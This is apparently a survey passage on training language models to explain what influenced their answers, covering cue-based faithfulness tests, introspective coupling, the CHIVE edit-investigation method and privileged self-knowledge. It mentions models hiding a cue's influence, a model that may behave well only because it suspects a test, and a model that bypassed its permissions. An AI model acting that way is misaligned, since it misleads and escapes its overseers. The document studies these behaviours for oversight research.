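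The choice of 5 as the top reward also affects how the model behaves. Reasoning usually earns 5 only if the cue changed the answer, because otherwise the observer can predict correctly from the answer alone. A high reward therefore encourages the model to give in to the cue as well as to admit that it did. Hase and Potts found that 5 kept the rate of giving in roughly constant for large models. A higher value could make a model give in more often, and a lower one could make it give in less while still helping the observer. Pres and colleagues describe this ambiguity, in which the same reward can change either the explanation or the behaviour it explains.

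### Results with cues

For cue-based pairs, Hase and Potts measure how well the observer can tell which answers the cue changed. A simple accuracy score would be misleading, because an observer who always said "the cue made no difference" would usually be right. They use the G-mean, which combines two rates:

G-mean = √(share of changed answers detected × share of unchanged answers recognised)

An observer who never detects a changed answer scores zero.

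Training raised the G-mean by about 35 points for gpt-oss-120b on sentence pairs, and by 31 to 48 points across the main experiments. Predictions from the answer alone stayed about as accurate as before, so the improvement came from the reasoning. On sentence pairs, the share of changed answers that the observer detected rose from 12% to 87%, with false alarms below 3%. (These rates would mean a rise of nearly 60 points in the G-mean, so they probably come from a different run.)

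The next table gives some of the other results. The first four rows are for gpt-oss-20b, a smaller model trained only on MMLU, a collection of exam questions.

| Model and test | G-mean before | G-mean after |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b, MMLU | 51% | 79% |
| gpt-oss-20b, school science questions | 55% | 90% |
| gpt-oss-20b, everyday ethics | 36% | 64% |
| gpt-oss-20b, medical exam questions | 25% | 72% |
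| Qwen3 4B, MMLU with new cues | 35% | 61% |
| Qwen3 235B, MMLU with new cues | 35% | 70% |

The ability carried over to other subjects and to cues the model had not seen in training. The largest Qwen3 model did no better than the smallest before training, but it improved more with training. Most of the benefit of size seems to come from increases among the smaller models, since the model with 235 billion parameters did not clearly outperform the one with 30 billion.

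Training usually changed the models' accuracy in answering the questions by no more than one or two percentage points. In one experiment, gpt-oss-120b was trained on school science questions, and its accuracy on harder science and engineering questions went from 90.2% to 90.1%.

Prompting helped much less than training. Hase and Potts tried asking Qwen3 235B to reason from general principles, to be exhaustive, or to follow a definition of faithfulness. The best prompt described the test, and it raised the G-mean by 11 points, compared with 36 for training. So the model could already describe some of the cue's influence when the prompt explained what the test measured. Letting gpt-oss-120b reason for longer made little difference.

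#### Why rewriting is faster

Hase and Potts also tried reinforcement learning without rewriting. The model wrote eight pieces of reasoning for each question, and training reinforced those that helped the observer. Rewriting reached a G-mean of 78% after about two hours, while reinforcement learning alone took more than ten, which is why Hase and Potts call rewriting "5x more efficient". The comparison used the observer that suited reinforcement learning best.

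A likely reason is that training can only reinforce an admission if the model makes one, and untrained models rarely do. Rewriting supplies the admission straight away. It also produced better results on new cues (81% against 67%) and barely changed the average length of the reasoning, from 137 words to 133. Reinforcement learning alone increased it to 187.

The drawback is that the admissions follow a script. The rewriting instructions tell the model to argue for the answer it gives without the cue, then state that it will change its answer because of the cue. The trained model's reply about the donut has this structure. A script can still be informative if the model uses it only when the cue matters, and the low rate of false alarms suggests that it does. But the untrained model never wrote that it first settled on "yes" and then deferred to the user. Training may have taught the model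 to reach its answer this way. If so, the reasoning faithfully describes what the trained model does but is little evidence of how the untrained model reached its answer.

#### Cues that argue against an answer

The method mostly failed with cues that argue against an option, such as a comment marking it as incorrect. For Qwen3 235B, the G-mean rose only from 53% to 57% on these cues, compared with 34% to 72% on cues that favour an option.

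Hase and Potts describe this as a failure to generalise, but the model had trained on these cues. It learned to handle the training questions perfectly, then failed on new questions with the same cues. It seems to have memorised which answers had changed without learning to recognise when a cue had changed an answer.

The failure is odd because each question had only two options, so a comment that rules out one implies the other. Cues against an answer changed 18% of answers, compared with 22% for cues in favour, so weak cues don't explain the failure. Hase and Potts suspect that the cause is language models' known difficulty with negation. A developer who tested only cues in favour of an answer would overestimate how reliably the trained model reports what influenced its answers.

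### Why general questions improved so little

On general pairs of sentence problems, training improved the observer's accuracy by about 2 points. On two of the four main datasets, everyday ethics and law, the observer improved just as much without seeing the model's reasoning. Training had made the model's answers there easier to predict without making its explanations more helpful. On MMLU, the observer's accuracy fell slightly.

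In one successful case, the model was asked whether "A man with a backpack looks upon white objects on the ground" implies that he is hiking. Before training, it answered no and reasoned that he might be on a street. The observer therefore expected a yes when the changed question put the man on a mountain trail, but the model said no again. After training, the model reasoned that he could just be standing, and the observer predicted its answer correctly.

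*Would this change your answer?* takes the contrast between 35 points and 2 as evidence that tests with cues overstate how well a method works in general. This argument has some merit, but part of the difference arises because the 35 points are a change in G-mean and the 2 points a change in accuracy. Suppose a cue changes 200 of 1,000 answers, and training lets the observer detect 140 of them instead of 40, with 24 false alarms both before and after.

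| | Before | After | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed answers detected | 40 of 200 | 140 of 200 | |
| Unchanged answers recognised | 776 of 800 | 776 of 800 | |
| G-mean | 44% | 82% | 38 points |
| Accuracy | 82% | 92% | 10 points |

The same improvement looks almost four times as large when we measure it by G-mean. In this invented example, a fair comparison would be roughly 10 points against 2, which is still a substantial difference.

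The rest probably comes from how easily the model can tell what it needs to explain. With cue-based pairs, the cue is in the prompt and the changed question always removes it, so the model only has to say whether the cue mattered. With general pairs, the change could be anything, and an explanation can't cover every variation of a question.

Hase and Potts tested this idea by putting the cue in the changed question instead, so the model had to describe in advance how it would react to a cue it couldn't see. It guessed, for example by explaining how it would treat a comment in the answer options when the changed question contained a professor's opinion. These guesses did not help the observer. The result supports the idea, because the cues were the same and only the model's knowledge of what would change differed.

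Rewriting succeeded nearly every time with cues, where the script applies, but at most 70% to 80% of the time with general pairs. Training on one kind of pair did not improve results on the other, so learning to admit that it deferred to a professor did not help a model give better reasons in general.

### Detecting an influence and disclosing it

Cheah and colleagues rewarded explanations written after the answer. They inserted a word or a user's opinion into the question and recorded whether the answer changed. The model got a reward of 1 if its explanation mentioned an insertion that had changed the answer or left out one that hadn't, and 0 otherwise. Half of the insertions changed the answer, so a model that always or never mentioned them would be right only half the time.

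They compared this with ordinary fine-tuning, in which the model learned to answer yes or no when asked whether the insertion had changed its answer. For random words, the correlation between Llama 3.1 8B's replies and the truth rose from about 0 to 0.54. But when asked to explain its answers, the fine-tuned model often gave generic explanations that did not mention the influence, so learning to detect influences had not taught it to disclose them. A developer who wants honest explanations may therefore have to train the explanations directly.

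Rewarding the explanations raised the correlation between influence and mention to 0.54 for Llama and 0.40 for Qwen3 8B with random words. The paper reports higher figures for user opinions, but they are identical to those for yes-or-no training, so they may be a copying error.

The models also did well on other datasets, but transfer between kinds of insertion was weak. After training on random words, Llama reached a correlation of 0.18 on user opinions. Training on opinions didn't help with random words, and Qwen3 showed no transfer in either direction. Explanations became shorter, especially those that didn't mention the insertion. Cheah and colleagues interpret this as caution, since a short explanation is less likely to mention something by mistake, but it may also leave out context that a reader needs.

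The main weakness is that Cheah and colleagues recorded the influences only once, before training. If the trained model's answers changed, the records no longer described it. They acknowledge that the scores may have risen partly because the model's answers drifted towards the old records. Doi and colleagues' targets have the same problem. Hase and Potts largely avoid it by running the model again in every round.

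### What the methods need and leave untested

| Method | What it needs | What it leaves untested |
|---|---|---|
| Doi and colleagues | The model's probabilities, with a run for each word of each text; some of its original training data | Longer explanations as targets; newer models; how often a random word would pass |
| Hase and Potts | An observer model; new runs and rewriting in every round | Cues from realistic misuse; reasoning that the model has a motive to distort |
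| Cheah and colleagues | Records of which insertions change the model's answer; a program that finds mentions | How far the answers drift; accuracy after training; models above 8 billion parameters |

This training can be inexpensive. Hase and Potts provide a small version of their experiment that takes about two and a half hours and costs $6.25. In that run, the G-mean for gpt-oss-20b rose from 47% to 82%.

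Choosing a judge for the explanations is harder. A program that searches for a word misses synonyms, so Cheah and colleagues may have penalised some honest explanations. An observer model can handle ordinary language, but *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that such observers can make predictions without relying on the explanation. Hase and Potts partly guard against this by also asking for a prediction without the reasoning. *Self-CTRL* (2026) also proposes scoring explanations by how well an observer can use them to predict behaviour. It points out that an explanation such as "I refuse prompts if and only if they contain the word 'bomb'" would be useful if true, even though the policy is poor, because it shows where the model refuses too much or too little.

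None of the three training studies in the table tested whether people could predict the models better after training, and none trained a second model on the first model's data for comparison. If Llama, trained on Qwen's data, could explain Qwen's answers as well as Qwen does, the training would have taught facts about Qwen that another model can also learn. *Would this change your answer?* did make this comparison for predictions about edited prompts, but its attempts to train free-text explanations had mixed results.

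## Training models to predict how an edit would change their answer

When a free-text explanation leaves out an influence, we can't tell whether the model failed to detect it or just didn't mention it. A question about a specific edit avoids this ambiguity. After a model rejects the biologist's CV, we could ask, "If the degree had been in computer science, would your answer have changed?" Running the edited CV in a fresh session gives the correct reply, so a developer can produce thousands of training examples without anyone judging an explanation.

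In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) added a hint such as "Hint: A", pointing to a random option, to multiple-choice questions from MMLU and recorded the model's answers with and without it. They then trained the model to say whether its answer would change without the hint, and what the new answer would be. Qwen3-8B got both parts right 8.9% of the time before training and 83.4% afterwards. The untrained model predicted a change in only 8.6% of cases, although about half of its answers changed.

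### Labels that go out of date

Like the records that Cheah and colleagues used, these labels can go out of date as training changes the model's answers. A model might at first choose A with "Hint: A" and B without it, then learn to ignore the hint and answer B both times. Li and colleagues accepted this because they considered explaining the original model more useful than insisting on strict self-explanation.

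Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective Coupling*, investigated which version of the model the trained model's explanations describe. They kept the old labels throughout training but added a penalty for changes in behaviour. Training tries to make this sum small, averaged over the examples:

*L* = −log *p*(*e* | *q*) + λ · KL(*p*₀(*y* | *x*) ‖ *p*(*y* | *x*))

In the first term, *q* is the question about the edit and *e* is the labelled explanation, so the term shrinks as the model becomes more likely to give that explanation. The second term compares the original model's probabilities *p*₀ for its answers *y* to an ordinary input *x* with the current model's probabilities *p*. The KL divergence is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they become less similar. If the original model gives B a probability of 0.8 and A 0.2, the divergence is 0.19 for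 a model that gives each option 0.5, and 0.83 for one that gives B 0.2 and A 0.8. The weight λ sets how much the divergence counts relative to the first term.

Guo and colleagues trained a separate copy of Qwen3-8B on each of three tasks:

- MMLU questions with a hint, as in the earlier study.
- Posts from the Reddit forum "Am I the Asshole?", where the model judges whether the writer is in the wrong. The cue is a system prompt, an instruction placed before the conversation, that introduces the story.
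- Harmful and harmless requests, where the model either complies or refuses. The cue is a system prompt about the user's role, such as a sex-education teacher preparing materials for adults.

The penalty reduced drift but did not eliminate it, so for some test questions the old label and the current behaviour implied different explanations. In those cases, the model's explanation matched its current behaviour 79% of the time on the exam questions, 82% on the Reddit posts and 63% on the requests. Guo and colleagues call this introspective coupling. The result is surprising because no training label described the new behaviour.

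An invented example with 1,000 exam questions shows how these cases affect the overall scores.

| Questions | Number | Explanation fits current behaviour | Explanation fits old label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old label still correct | 840 | 756 | 756 |
| Old label out of date | 160 | 126 | 34 |
| All | 1,000 | 882 (88%) | 790 (79%) |

The scores on the exam questions were 88% for current behaviour and 78.5% for the old labels. Most of the old-label score comes from questions where both versions of the model behave alike.

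The lower figure for requests may partly reflect noise. The researchers labelled each request by sampling a full response and having another model judge whether it was a refusal, so some apparent changes in behaviour may be random.

The score could also have risen because the new behaviour was easier to predict than the old, even without any link between explanations and behaviour. To test this, Guo and colleagues trained a fresh copy of Qwen3-8B on the first trained model's behaviour and explanations. The copy matched these training labels 78.5% of the time, the same rate at which the first model had matched the original labels, so the new behaviour was no easier to learn. The copy's explanations also matched its own current behaviour better than they matched the labels.

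On the exam questions, this could happen fairly simply. The prompt that asks about the hint also contains the exam question, so the model can work out its answer without the hint and report that. If training has changed which option the model prefers, the report will change too. This would still be a form of self-prediction, but it wouldn't require the model to store facts about its own habits.

### When the explanations keep up

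Without the penalty, the explanations instead fitted the old labels better than the current behaviour. Even a very light penalty was enough to produce coupling. Guo and colleagues varied λ over five orders of magnitude and found coupling from about 0.005 upwards, while their main experiments used 1.

They argue that the training labels must match the model's current behaviour often enough. To test this, they generated new labels at every training step, keeping a set fraction correct for the current model and replacing the rest with random wrong answers. Coupling appeared when at least 70% of the labels were correct. At 60% or less, the explanations became poor by either standard. The model's behaviour had drifted about equally far from the original in every case, so similarity to the labels mattered more than similarity to the original model.

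Three other results fit this account less well. In one experiment, Guo and colleagues trained Qwen on explanations derived from the behaviour of Llama 3.1 8B, while the penalty kept its answers close to the original Qwen's. The labels for the two models agreed on only 53% of examples, yet Qwen's explanations still matched its own behaviour best. Their accuracy fell from 88% to 69%. Guo and colleagues take this to suggest that similar models could share labels, but 53% is well below the 70% threshold. This may be because they used a learning rate five times higher in the threshold experiment, since wrong labels did little damage at the usual rate. The threshold may therefore depend on the training setup as well as the labels.

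Guo and colleagues count their results at high learning rates as evidence against their own account. The learning rate sets how far each training step moves the model, and at high rates the model drifted far from the behaviour its labels described. Under their account, this should have destroyed the coupling. Although the explanations became less accurate overall, their lead in fitting the model's current behaviour grew.

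Part of that growth comes simply from having more outdated labels. In the invented example, the gap between the two scores is 9 points with 160 outdated labels. With 400, it would be 23 points if the explanations followed current behaviour just as often where labels were outdated. Similarly, the gap may have disappeared at the lowest learning rate because so few labels were out of date. But under this account, explanations should stop following current behaviour when agreement gets too low, and they didn't. Guo and colleagues leave the question open, and suggest that large training steps might lead the model to reuse the computation behind its answers.

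The third problem comes from LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added weights instead of the whole model. The rank of a LoRA adapter determines how many weights it adds. Adapters with a rank of 80 or less showed no coupling, although they changed the model's behaviour less than full training did. Coupling appeared at rank 96 and grew stronger up to rank 256, so agreement with the labels can't be the only condition for coupling.

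### Evidence from inside the model

If a model explains an answer using the same computation that produced it, a change inside the model that affects either the answer or the explanation should affect both. Guo and colleagues tested this with activation patching, which takes some of the numbers a model computes while processing one prompt and inserts them while it processes another.

They paired exam questions that had the same hint but different outcomes. In one question, the answer would change without the hint, and in the other it would not. They copied activations between the two at one layer and word position at a time, then measured the effect on the answer:

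effect = (score after patching − score for the receiving prompt) / (score for the source prompt − score for the receiving prompt)

The scores are the raw values the model assigns to a particular output. An effect of 0 means the patch left the score unchanged, and 1 means the receiving prompt produces the same score as the source. The researchers repeated the measurement for the explanation, then checked whether the patches that most affected the answer also most affected the explanation.

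| Model | Correlation between the two effects |
|---|---|
| Trained with the penalty | 0.89 |
| Trained without the penalty | 0.53 |
| Untrained | 0.20 |

The untrained model can barely do the explanation task, so the comparison between the two trained models is more informative. It suggests that explanations depend more on the same internal information as answers when training includes the penalty. It doesn't prove that a single process produces both, because any position that carries information about the question could affect both outputs, even if separate computations use that information afterwards.

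Guo and colleagues also measured how patches affected the model's answer without the hint, since that is the answer the explanation describes. The effects on the answer and the explanation were correlated when they patched from a question whose answer would change into one whose answer wouldn't, but not when they patched in the opposite direction. This setup was noisier because the two prompts no longer shared the words being patched, but nobody has explained the asymmetry.

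### Explaining behaviour learned elsewhere

Developers rarely train a model on explanations alone, and other training can change its behaviour much more. To test whether a model's explanations would reflect such changes, Guo and colleagues wrote nonsense questions, such as which "microphase label" the "Lomar schema" assigns to a "sorvian crystal specimen". They trained Qwen to give particular answers to these questions while it learned to explain its answers to ordinary exam questions. Qwen never saw an explanation for a nonsense question, but it explained its answers correctly 90.5% of the time on the nonsense questions it had trained on and 79.8% of the time on new ones. It could not have relied on general knowledge, and a copy of Qwen trained to explain exam answers but not trained on the nonsense questions predicted these answers at chance level.

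The effect also held in four more realistic mixtures, including one with warm, empathetic conversations, which make models more likely to agree with users. Guo and colleagues hope that a model could in this way report unintended effects of its training without new labels.

The model's behaviour has to vary enough for the labels to be informative. Qwen so rarely switched to refusing a request when the role description was absent that it never learned to predict this change. Training can also harm other abilities. Accuracy on school math problems fell by about 5 points after training on one mixture, which combined explanations of refusals with ordinary web text, though the study doesn't separate the effects of the two. Each model also learned to explain only one kind of cue.

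### Finding influences nobody planted

With a planted hint, the researchers already know which part of the prompt might matter and which answer it favours. *Would this change your answer?* introduces a method for finding influences that nobody planted. The method, CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits), has four steps:

1. Sample. The model under study responds to thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations between people and chatbots, 10 or 30 times each.
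2. Screen. An investigator model, usually Claude Opus 4.6, reads the responses and picks out unexpected behaviour. It also writes a fixed yes-or-no question for deciding whether a response shows that behaviour.
3. Investigate. The investigator edits the prompt in 5 to 15 different ways and runs the model again after each edit. A separate model applies the yes-or-no question to every response, which gives the rate of the behaviour before and after each edit.
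4. Verify. A judge model scores how well the experiments support the investigator's explanation, and the researchers discard investigations with low scores.

In one case, Gemma 3 27B had to explain a piece of animation code containing a function called randomNum(max, min). The function multiplies a random number between 0 and 1 by "max", rounds down and adds "min". For randomNum(10, 2), the rounded number is between 0 and 9, so the result is between 2 and 11. Gemma said the result was between 2 and 9, and it made this kind of mistake in 26 of 30 responses. When the investigator renamed the parameters "a" and "b", only 1 response in 30 contained the error. The names had apparently misled the model, even though its step-by-step account of the calculation was correct.

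The researchers turn such experiments into claims that an edit would change how often the behaviour occurs by at least 30 percentage points. They count a claim as true if the edit moved the rate by 50 points or more, and as false if it moved it by 15 points or less. They leave out edits with effects in between. The table shows the results of these rules for some of the edits to the randomNum prompt.

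| Edit | Error rate (87% without an edit) | Claim |
|---|---|---|
| Rename the parameters "a" and "b" | 3% | True |
| Rename them "range" and "offset" | 20% | True |
| Ask the model to find bugs | 43% | Left out |
| Rename them "upper" and "lower" | 57% | Left out |
| Add a comment explaining what the parameters do | 73% | False |
| Show the function without the surrounding code | 93% | False |

False claims are plausible because each one comes from an edit that the investigator thought worth testing. The table also shows why the researchers don't treat the investigator's written explanation as the truth. In this case, the investigator rejected the idea that Gemma had noticed the bug but was avoiding it to be helpful, even though asking for bugs had halved the error rate.

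### Training on the claims

The researchers trained two models to judge claims about themselves. Each example contained a conversation, the model's response and a follow-up message with a claim, and the model had to answer yes or no. Qwen3-8B trained on 36,824 claims from Opus's investigations, which cost about $26,000. Since Qwen3-8B might simply have absorbed some of Opus's greater ability, they also had the much larger Qwen3.5-397B investigate itself and train on 40,368 of the resulting claims. Half of the claims in each set were true.

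To save money, they ran each version of a training prompt only 10 times. If a behaviour occurs half the time with or without an edit, its rate in two sets of 10 responses will differ by 50 percentage points or more about 4% of the time, so a few of the training labels are probably wrong. The test claims are more reliable because they rest on 30 responses per version.

#### Results on cues

None of the training targeted planted cues, so the researchers used them as a test. One set had Reddit posts followed by the user's opinion of who was in the wrong, and the other had exam questions with cues such as a professor's suggested answer. The model had given the answer the cue favoured in every case, and removing the cue changed that answer in half of them. For comparison, Claude Opus 4.8 read the same transcripts and answered the same questions about the Qwen models.

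The table shows how often each predictor predicted a change in the answer, first in cases where the answer changed and then in cases where it didn't. Accuracy, in brackets, follows from those two rates.

| Predictor | User's opinion | Exam cues |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 100% / 100% (50%) | 99% / 99% (50%) |
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 82% / 9% (87%) | 83% / 53% (65%) |
| Opus 4.8 on Qwen3-8B | 67% / 12% (78%) | 75% / 10% (83%) |
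| Qwen3.5-397B, untrained | 0% / 0% (50%) | 19% / 1% (59%) |
| Qwen3.5-397B, trained | 11% / 0% (56%) | 45% / 1% (72%) |
| Opus 4.8 on Qwen3.5-397B | 32% / 3% (65%) | 62% / 3% (80%) |

Both models improved on both sets. Qwen3-8B answered yes to almost everything before training, but afterwards it was better than Opus at detecting the influence of a user's opinion. The larger model still answered yes far too rarely after training, missing 89% of the cases where a user's opinion had changed its verdict.

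The study describes the trained models as approaching or matching Opus. That comparison relies partly on AUROC, the probability that a predictor scores a randomly chosen true claim higher than a randomly chosen false one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. A model can rank claims well and still answer no to nearly all of them, as the larger Qwen does. A developer could correct this by lowering the threshold for a yes, but a user who asks the model directly would get the wrong answer.

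Opus also had an advantage on the exam questions, because it could get some predictions right by knowing the subject. The cues pointed to random options, including correct ones, and a model is more likely to give the same answer without a cue if that answer is correct.

#### Results on new investigations

The researchers also tested the models on claims from investigations kept out of training, some from the same collection of conversations and others from PETRI, an automated tool that puts a model through long scenarios designed to reveal misbehaviour. Both models did substantially better than their untrained versions on both sources, and every AUROC was within 0.03 of Opus's.

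The researchers had filtered these test claims to remove those with vague causes, edits that changed several things at once, or results they could not reproduce. On the unfiltered claims from ordinary conversations, the trained models scored slightly higher than Opus, by 0.015 for Qwen3-8B and 0.033 for Qwen3.5-397B. Most of this lead came from claims about behaviour without a clear cause, where Qwen3-8B scored 0.848 and Opus scored 0.822. Training may have taught the models which of their behaviours change easily, which is hard to learn from a single transcript.

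These results are better than those from training on planted cues alone. In Hase and Potts's experiments, training on cues did not help with general questions. According to *Would this change your answer?*, no earlier training of this kind had transferred to an entirely new setting. The larger model matched Opus, but this is a limited achievement because Opus had no training on Qwen's behaviour and saw only the transcript. A different model trained on the same claims did just as well, so the improvement does not necessarily depend on information that only the model has about itself.

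#### Whether outdated labels mattered

The claims describe the models as they were before training, so these labels can go out of date too. To test whether outdated labels had limited the smaller model, the researchers trained another version of Qwen3-8B with a penalty like the one Guo and colleagues used. This version's behaviour on ordinary prompts hardly changed, but its predictions were no better.

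This is consistent with the results on coupling. If explanations follow the current behaviour anyway, or if the behaviour relevant to the claims had barely drifted, removing the drift would help little. Coupling also may not have occurred here, since the researchers used rank-64 LoRA adapters, and Guo and colleagues saw no coupling at that rank in their own experiments. The penalty may still be useful because it could let a developer add this training last, after all other tuning, without changing how the model behaves.

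### Free-text explanations from the same investigations

A yes-or-no prediction helps only someone who already suspects a particular cause. To get models to name causes themselves, the researchers also trained them to write the investigator's report, including the likely causes, the rejected ones and the experiments for each, but the results were much weaker.

For questions with planted cues, the researchers asked each model why it had given its answer. Qwen3.5-397B correctly mentioned or left out the cue 59% of the time before training and 68% afterwards, compared with 64% for Opus. Qwen3-8B did not improve. Before training, it almost never cited the cue. Afterwards, it cited a user's opinion about as often when the opinion had changed its answer (84% of cases) as when it hadn't (82%).

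On the new investigations, five other models tried to predict the effects of edits, with and without the explanations. Explanations from the model before training didn't help any of them. Explanations from the trained model helped the weakest observers, such as Gemma 3 12B, but made the strongest ones less accurate. These explanations named specific edits with great confidence but were often wrong. An unreliable explanation may still help a weak observer, which can't infer much from the transcript, but it may lead a strong observer to abandon a correct prediction.

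The format of the training examples may have encouraged this confidence. For instance, the report on randomNum gives an error rate of about 57% with "upper" and "lower", a figure that an investigator had measured. A model that learns to write such reports will produce similar figures for experiments that nobody has run.

The researchers suggest that their tests may understate what the models learned, because a good explanation of a long conversation may not mention the edit being tested. When they looked only at behaviour with a single clear trigger, the trained models named the trigger more often than the untrained ones. They consider this result preliminary because the same process produced both the training examples and the test.

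### Why not just run the edit?

One objection is that anyone who can ask a model how an edit would change its answer can usually make the edit and find out. The CHIVE paper accepts this, stating that accurate predictions of this kind are not useful in themselves. It offers a reply, but there is a simpler one based on cost.

In *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task*, Levy, Goldberg and Stickland (2026) trained a separate copy of a model to read one of the model's responses, including its reasoning, and predict how removing each part of the prompt would affect the answer. To measure those effects directly, they ran every version of a prompt 10 times. A prompt with eight removable parts would require 90 long responses, including 10 for the original prompt, while the trained copy needs only a single pass over one response.

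When a separate copy of Qwen3.5-2B was trained to predict how edits would change the original model's answers, its predictions had a rank correlation of 0.65 with the measured effects, compared with 0.52 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 0.42 for GPT-5.4. The copy used less than a ten-thousandth of the compute of those larger models, which could make it practical to flag doubtful answers for human review in a service that handles millions of requests. Training a separate copy also keeps the labels from becoming outdated, because the original model never changes.

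Levy and colleagues still needed many runs to create the training data, and predictions were much less accurate on a new kind of task without further training. Their forecaster also returns numbers, not an explanation. They argue that a model's reasoning contains information about its future behaviour that other readers miss. But including the reasoning only slightly improved predictions of the effect of removing text. With another model as the target, the correlation was 0.72 with the reasoning and 0.71 without it.

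*Would this change your answer?* replies that predicting the effects of edits is practice for questions that no one can settle by experiment. For example, a model might refrain from harming someone only because it suspects it is being tested. The obvious experiment is to make the scenario more realistic and see whether the model's behaviour changes. But *Evaluating Explanations of LLM Behavior In The Wild with Counterfactual Experiments*, an online version of the study, points out how hard it would be to build a convincing scenario in which a model has the chance to kill a person. If a method fails on questions with known answers, we have little reason to trust it on a question like that.

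Claims about what a model believed can also depend on untested edits. The researchers' summary of *Would this change your answer?* gives the example of a model that bypassed its permissions, apparently because it viewed the bypass as legitimate. This explanation is reassuring only if the model would not have bypassed its permissions if it had believed the bypass was forbidden.

This reply justifies the test better than it justifies relying on the trained models. Every label comes from a cause that someone could remove by editing a prompt, and a model may learn to recognise such causes without getting better at reporting a suspicion that it is being tested. Li and colleagues acknowledge this gap and recommend that, when the stakes are high, people always check a model's self-descriptions with more rigorous methods, such as experiments on its inputs or internals. In the cases the reply covers,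 experiments on the inputs may not be possible. The CHIVE researchers tried three tools that read a model's internal activations, and none helped Opus 4.8 predict the effects of edits.

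## Whether a model knows more about itself than an outsider can learn

A model can predict its own answers without special insight into itself. It can use general knowledge or, after training, records of its past answers. Another model could use the same sources.

Privileged access is information about itself that a model can use and that an outside observer with the same behavioural data cannot. Testing for privileged access requires comparing the model's explanations with an outsider's, because accuracy alone is not enough. Li considers the comparison fair only if the outsider has equal resources for training and answering and can see the model's inputs and outputs. If the outsider then does just as well, a developer could train a separate model to explain the original one without losing accuracy.

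### Training two models on the same records

The standard test has four steps:

1. Record how a target model behaves on many prompts.
2. Train the target to predict these records. This is the self-trained model.
3. Train a different model on the same records. This is the cross-trained model.
4. Ask both to predict the target's behaviour on new prompts.

If the self-trained model does better, it may just be the more capable of the two. Researchers therefore repeat the test with the roles reversed. Let *a*(*T*, *E*) be the accuracy of model *E* at predicting target *T*. The average advantage of self-prediction for models 1 and 2 is

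½ · [(*a*(1, 1) − *a*(1, 2)) + (*a*(2, 2) − *a*(2, 1))]

Each of the two models predicts both itself and the other, so any general difference in their skill cancels out, as does any difference in how predictable they are.

*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) points out that two models may differ in their training data or in what they learn easily, and that a model could predict itself better than an outsider can for this reason, without any introspection. The target already has the habits being predicted, while an outsider has to learn them and stop relying on its own. Comparing the two models' accuracy doesn't cancel out this advantage.

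### Predicting a property of an unwritten answer

The test comes from *Looking Inward* (2024), in which Binder, Chua and colleagues asked models hypothetical questions about their own short answers. For example, they asked what the second character of a model's response would be if it were prompted to complete "Near the summits of Mount". A model that would write "Fuji" should reply "u". They also asked whether the model would give an even number, or choose the more wealth-seeking of two options. They asked for a property of the answer because a model asked for its whole answer could ignore the hypothetical and just respond to the prompt.

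The models trained on about 30,000 examples from six datasets and took the test on six others, without writing out any reasoning. The table shows the results for two of them.

| Target | Llama 70B's predictions | GPT-4o's predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-4o | 36.6% | 49.4% |

Each model predicted its own behavior better than the other model did, by an average of 15 percentage points. GPT-4 showed a similar advantage, but GPT-3.5's was only 0.8 points.

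More data did not make the outside models as accurate as models predicting themselves. In a separate analysis, GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama levelled off at 35.2% after about 10,000 examples. Its accuracy at predicting GPT-4, a model from the same company, levelled off at 36.2%, while GPT-4 predicted itself with 49.6% accuracy.

Binder and colleagues think it unlikely that the models had already memorised facts about themselves, because the untrained models did little or no better than always guessing the most common answer. But the untrained models refused about half of the hypothetical questions, and each refusal counted as a wrong prediction, which weakens this evidence.

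Changing the model provides a better argument against memorisation. The researchers took the self-trained GPT-4o and trained it further on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with no hypothetical questions in this further training. On prompts where the model's behaviour had changed, its predictions matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7% of the time. Guo and colleagues later found the same pattern in explanations of hints.

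The self-trained models could also often predict how likely each of their possible answers was, even though they had trained only on the most likely answer to each prompt. For example, if a model names a cat 60% of the time, a bear 30% and a bat 10%, it should predict "a" as the second letter with 70% probability. When Llama predicted the second letter of an animal's name, self-training reduced the average error in these probabilities from 23.0 to 8.7 points, while the error for the cross-trained model fell only to 21.3. Llama had no clear advantage of this kind for some other properties, including ethical choices.

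Binder and colleagues suggest that the models simulate themselves. A model would first compute its answer internally, then extract the answer's second letter. Models probably can't compute a long response in full before replying, which would explain why they mostly failed on properties of longer responses, such as the main character's name in a story. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) object that self-simulation would be a very limited form of introspection, because it gives a model its output but not the reasons for it.

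#### Why later papers describe the result differently

Hase and Potts cite this study as evidence that models predict themselves better than other models do, while *Would this change your answer?* cites it as finding no privileged access. Both are right, but they refer to different experiments. Models had an advantage in predicting themselves on the hypothetical questions, but not when Binder and colleagues asked them to predict whether they would change an answer if the user replied "Are you sure?" In that experiment, Llama 70B predicted itself correctly 74.5% of the time, while GPT-4o, trained on the same data, predicted Llama correctly 76.5% of the time.

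They also found no advantage in the experiments closest to self-explanation, where a model had to say whether someone's opinion had influenced its answer. The models learned to do better than the 50% expected from guessing, but an outsider could learn to do so too.

### Explaining features, patches and hints

Li and colleagues tested privileged access with three kinds of explanation. For one kind, they trained several explainer models to describe the features of Llama 3.1 8B. A feature is a pattern in the numbers a model computes that becomes active for certain inputs, such as city names. The researchers inserted the pattern into the explainer as if it were a word and asked what it meant.

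The table compares them, with all scores out of 100. The first is another model's rating of how closely each description matched a reference label. The second measures how well descriptions of complete internal states, which the explainers had not trained on, predicted where those patterns would be active. Similarity measures how closely the explainer's internal numbers match the target's on the same text.

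| Explainer | Similarity to the target | Features | Complete states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B (the target) | | 76.2 | 49.7 |
| Llama 3 8B | 97% | 77.0 | 49.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 85% | 77.1 | 46.9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, with prior alignment | 21% | 74.1 | 33.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.1% | 70.3 | 21.1 |
| Copying the label of the most similar training feature | | 58.5 | 38.9 |

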